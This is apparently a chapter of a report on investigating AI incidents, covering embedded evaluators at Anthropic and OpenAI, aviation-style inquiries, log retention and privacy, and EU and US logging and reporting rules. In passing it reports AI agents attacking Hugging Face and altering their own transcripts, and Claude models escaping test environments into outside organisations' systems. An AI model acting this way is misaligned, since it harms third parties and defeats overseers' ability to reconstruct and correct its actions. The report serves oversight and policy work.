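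METR's questions go beyond those of an ordinary postmortem to include whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fix addresses the cause. To answer them, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data and retrain, the kind of experiment missing from the sycophancy review. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

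In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, examine their models and safety practices. The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
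| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Staff statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text. METR is in the highest of three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. Ten days earlier, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial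 control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers three assessors: Transluce, METR and Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

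These limits would matter more in an incident review than in a general assessment. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Messages written at the time are often the best record of what staff knew, and an inquiry into the decision of 27 June would need them. Under Transluce's terms, public findings also could not have covered an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

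None of OpenAI's four assignments is a review of a particular incident. Anthropic's terms let METR publish on incidents, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is investigating cases in which Claude models got from test environments into outside organisations' systems. The article also describes a conflict of interest with Accenture, another Anthropic evaluator, because Anthropic pays it directly and the two run a joint business group. The companies choose all their assessors, who have no power to compel anything.

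A public body could have that power. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but because its purpose is to establish liability, the company has good reason not to volunteer anything.

### The aviation model

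Aviation separates finding causes from assigning liability. Under the international rules, known as Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates independently of both the airlines and the aviation regulator. It can subpoena evidence, and the law bars using its reports in civil suits for damages.

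In an air accident investigation, the manufacturer and the airline help gather facts because investigators need their expertise, but the investigation board does the analysis and writes the report. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison fits because resident examiners watch for risks before anything goes wrong. AI companies could use both resident examiners and an investigation board.

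The NTSB also has a practical answer to the root-cause dispute. It normally names a probable cause and lists contributing factors, so readers can see what it considers most important and what else played a part.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the 2009 landing of a US Airways jet on the Hudson River shows how a replay can correct for hindsight. In a simulator, some pilots who turned back the moment the engines failed reached a runway, but they already knew what had happened and what to do. When investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to understand the situation and decide, the attempt to return failed.

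If the provider has kept the model, investigators of an AI incident can run it again thousands of times. This gives them an advantage over aviation investigators, but they lack aviation's mandatory recorders and long history of shared reports. Ezell and colleagues note that such reports let investigators look for patterns across many cases.

The National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any addressed to it, and the board publishes whether each recommendation is open or closed and whether it found the response acceptable. No public body was responsible for keeping a similar record of the changes OpenAI promised in May 2025.

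## How long records are kept and what the law requires

Most deployers have no legal duty to log what their AI systems do, and those that record everything soon face restrictions under privacy law. How much of a run's record is still available when someone investigates depends on contracts, data protection rules and, since 2024, a growing set of AI laws.

### Why evidence and privacy conflict

The lamp shop's investigator needs the customer's exact words, but those words may include a home address or a remark about an illness. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as when the data is needed for legal claims. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the shop has to choose one and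 be able to justify it.

Deleting records early protects customers from thieves and curious staff, but it can also remove the proof that an agent wronged them. Suppose a fault affects runs at a steady rate and someone notices it after *d* days. If the shop deletes records after *r* days, and *r* is less than *d*, it still has records of *r*/*d* of the affected runs. Wu's longest silent failure, the blocked backup, lasted 60 days. He would have had records of half the affected runs with 30 days' retention, and about 12% with seven. Either way, he would have lost the records of the first failed run and the last good one before it, which together are the best evidence of what changed.

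### What model providers keep

The provider's copy of a model call may be the only one that includes the full reasoning trace. It usually doesn't last long. The terms that the main providers published in 2025 for business use of their models were as follows:

- OpenAI kept inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless the law required longer.
- Anthropic deleted them within 30 days, but could keep material that it had flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven.
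- Google kept prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse.

Consumer terms can be very different. From autumn 2025, Anthropic kept consumers' chats for up to five years if the consumer allowed training on them. Retention periods vary by product and contract, and providers revise them, so a deployer should check which period applies to it before an incident.

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs after returning the answer. Despite the name, Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers, and these agreements generally do not cover features that depend on stored data, such as uploaded files.

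Zero retention applies to the provider's copy, so a deployer can still keep its own. But the deployer can no longer check its log against an independent one, the way Dai and colleagues did, or recover any reasoning that the provider withheld. The response identifier may lead only to a time and a server. A deployer with a zero-retention agreement should therefore save every response in full.

### When a court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

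A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they argued that people who used it to get around a paywall were likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might have required OpenAI to erase. OpenAI objected that the order broke its commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

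According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero retention, for whom there were no records to preserve.

The duty to save all new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, and to keep saving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The parties then disputed who could read the logs. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and supply only the relevant chats. Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026.

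The publishers had a good reason to refuse OpenAI's offer, because an unfiltered sample avoids the omissions that selection can introduce. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the later Hugging Face attack missed most of the agents' activity. But for more than four months, the May 2025 order also preserved the deleted conversations of a vast number of people who had no part in the case. A hold limited to particular accounts or runs would have been far less intrusive, but it would have required someone to identify the relevant ones.

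### Compromises and what they cost an investigator

Deployers have several ways to keep useful evidence without keeping everything:

| Compromise | How it protects people | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention, with a hold after an alarm | The deployer deletes most text within weeks | Everything older than the retention period when the alarm comes |
| Separate storage of content and metadata | The deployer can delete text early and keep timings and versions | After deletion, any test that depends on what the model read |
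| Redaction | Staff never see names, addresses or card numbers | An exact replay, and any clue inside the removed text |
| Encryption, with a log of who opened what | Nobody can read a message unnoticed | Time, and the whole record if someone loses the key |
| Longer retention for risky tools | Ordinary conversations disappear first | Harm from runs that used no risky tool, such as bad advice |

The hold is the most valuable of these and the easiest to get wrong. It has to cover the records stored by the provider and tool owners before their deletion schedules erase them, and if it fails, there may be no alert.

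Metadata stored separately from content can be kept for years, but it is rarely enough to identify the cause of a failure, as the lamp refund showed. A shop that keeps content for 30 days and metadata for a year therefore has 30 days to investigate most failures.

Redaction hinders an investigation less if the software always replaces a given name with the same code, so that an investigator can still see that two messages came from one person. Redaction also has to preserve the text that affected the model. The phrase "one of ten lamps" identifies nobody, but a filter that removes all numbers would delete the quantity even when it explains the incident. A filter that removes addresses could also delete an attacker's instruction hidden in an address field. Keeping the encrypted original for a short time, and the redacted version for longer, gives investigators a chance to notice that something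 important was removed while they can still recover it.

Keeping records longer for risky tools requires little extra storage. The shop has 100,000 runs a day, 2,000 of which end in refunds. If it keeps the text of refund runs for 180 days and of all others for 30, it holds 360,000 refund runs and 2.94 million others at any time. That is about 18% of the 18 million runs it would hold if it kept everything for 180 days. A sensible policy would also encrypt the records and put an immediate hold on deletion whenever anyone reports a wrong payment.

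### The logging rules of the EU AI Act

The logging rules in the EU AI Act of 2024 cover only "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the two groups of systems that count as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A refund agent or a coding assistant would not normally be in either group, so these rules would not have required the lamp shop or PocketOS to log anything.

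The European Commission's *Article 12*, the main provision, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

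Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act, as quoted in a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

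The duty covers only logs that a company controls, which leaves a large gap. If a software firm sells a recruitment agent that runs on another company's model, the software firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 19 applies to its logs. Article 19 does not obviously apply to the model company's raw reasoning traces or server records, and the employer that uses the agent controls neither.

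Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker can compromise an agent in small steps, so the logs of the first step may expire before anyone recognises the attack. Similarly, a rejected job applicant who discovers a pattern of discrimination after eight months may find that the relevant logs have expired.

### What Article 12 leaves open

The law sets minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It need not include images that produced no match, so if the system failed to recognise someone, an investigator with only the minimum log could not find out why.

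For every other system, the Act states the purposes of logging but does not list the fields to record. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents. A regulator could still argue that an agent's logs are inadequate without them, because Article 12 calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. This flexibility is defensible, since a list of fields written in 2024 would have suited chatbots better than today's agents. But a company can log very little and claim to comply, and nobody will know whether it is right until a regulator or court decides.

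AESIA's non-binding guide suggests what an official reader might expect. It describes a record as including information about inputs, predictions and errors. Its list of common attributes starts with a unique identifier, the identity of the user or system that logged the event, and a description of the contents. An agent's log could include all of these and still omit the document that misled the agent.

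The logging rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. According to Legal 500, these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

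Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment system that goes on sale to private employers in 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 12 if its design doesn't change significantly.

### Two standards in preparation

Two technical standards should make Article 12 more specific. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it and connects it to the Act. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

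The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, model drift (a gradual decline in how well a model fits its data) and human intervention. This improves on Article 12. Logging requests and outcomes could reveal a wrong refund that raised no error. But none of the draft's clause headings mentions tool calls, memory or delegation.

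*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes the information that each log entry should contain. Most of it concerns errors, including their codes and severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and escalation. Entries should also contain timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Such records are much better suited to failures that trigger an error than to those that go undetected. The European draft that VDE describes requires no fixed format, although an annex offers a sample data structure, and it calls for long-term storage only of logs that a company needs for legal or regulatory reasons. According to VDE, the draft also covers how to identify the events to log, monitoring by providers and deployers, instructions for use, and special rules for biometric identification.

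Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the first had reached the final-draft stage and the second the enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment on a draft. A catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of June 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first logging duties apply.

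### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

The Act's reporting duty is in a different chapter. Under European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
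- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 73 applies. It may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the postponed provisions include Article 6, which defines high-risk systems.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts infrastructure or involves an infringement that affects people across several countries. The first report may be incomplete.

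The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes how to interpret these rules. Under the draft, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the system's failure. The link can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on the system's wrong reading of a scan. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and on a large scale, for example when a recruitment system excludes candidates by gender. Deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours and take over its duties if they get no answer within another 24 hours.

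Under the draft, an incident does not count if it results from wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected errors by users. The company makes the first judgement itself, and this exclusion gives it a reason to attribute incidents to user error. Poor logs may also make it harder for a provider to see a causal link, which could reduce the number of incidents it has to report. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the duty applies only once harm has occurred, so a compromised agent that has not yet hurt anyone does not trigger it.

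After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This restriction is the most useful rule for an investigator because it could preserve evidence that a hasty rollback would destroy. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files as possible alterations. It does not list routine deletion of old logs, which can destroy just as much evidence without anyone touching the system.

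Companies that build both a system and the model underneath it will usually report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can inspect these companies' premises, copy records, question staff, demand access to AI systems, and order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary. Like the order in the New York Times case, such an order cannot recover anything already deleted.

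### Duties on the developers of large models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 of the AI Act requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to do so in Commitment 9.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that signatories to the Code promise to monitor the news, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report problems. Their incident reports cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four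 weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Signatories also promise to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

In November 2025, the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The reporting duties are already in force, and Legal 500 notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

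In the United States, the main duties come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

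Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the fourth kind would be the most likely to cover it. The agents' tampering with their own transcripts might qualify, but METR and Redwood did not establish this tampering until their third visit, a month after the attack. Whether a developer has something to report can depend on records it has not yet examined.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Unlike a reporting deadline, an audit could show before an incident whether a company's records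 are good enough.

The table compares the main reporting duties. It includes the GDPR because that law also covers ordinary deployers. The GDPR would apply to the lamp shop, for instance, if a planted email led the agent to leak customers' addresses.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Must the underlying logs be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Yes, for at least six months if under the company's control, once the postponed rules apply |
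| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | Incident documentation for five years; no general duty for logs of runs |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No general duty |
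| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No general duty |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the personal data | Data breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Must document the breach; no general duty for logs |

### Whether a compliant report would establish the cause

Suppose that in March 2028 a recruitment agent rejects almost every woman who applies for a job. Its provider reports on time that the system produced biased rankings, that the root cause was model bias, and that the provider has corrected the prompt. The report could satisfy Article 73, which requires an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action but does not specify what evidence the report must contain.

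An outsider could not check that explanation. The agent might have followed a new line in its prompt, read an old document that described past hires as ideal candidates, or ranked the women lower despite neutral instructions. If the provider's log contains only the time, the applicant's number and the decision, even the provider may have to guess which of these happened.

A report under the Code of Practice would be more useful than one under California law, because it must describe the chain of events and the model's part in it. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. But the root cause analysis in a Code of Practice report is the company's conclusion, and readers can check it only against records the company still has.

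Early deadlines make a first explanation even less reliable. OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, before METR and Redwood had the transcripts that changed the account of the agents' motives. Regulators still need early reports to limit harm, so the Code's later updates and final report are essential. They give a company a formal occasion to correct its first explanation.

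A regulator with the AI Office's powers could go well beyond the report by copying the logs, questioning staff and testing the system. It would have a fair chance of establishing the cause if the provider had logged the context and the regulator acted before the retention period ran out. Applicants, journalists and most researchers don't have these powers.

Publishing more would help them, but it could also discourage reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing the narrative in standardised reports with categories broad enough that each contains several cases. This protects the people involved, but it would obscure what was distinctive about unusual failures, which others can learn the most from. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has tried to reassure companies by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

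Pustozerova and colleagues recommend European aviation law as a model for Article 73. It combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes the identities of the people involved, and generally protects those who report from punishment. Removing names would hardly hinder an investigator of the recruitment agent, because the evidence that distinguishes the possible causes is in the prompt, the documents and the rankings.
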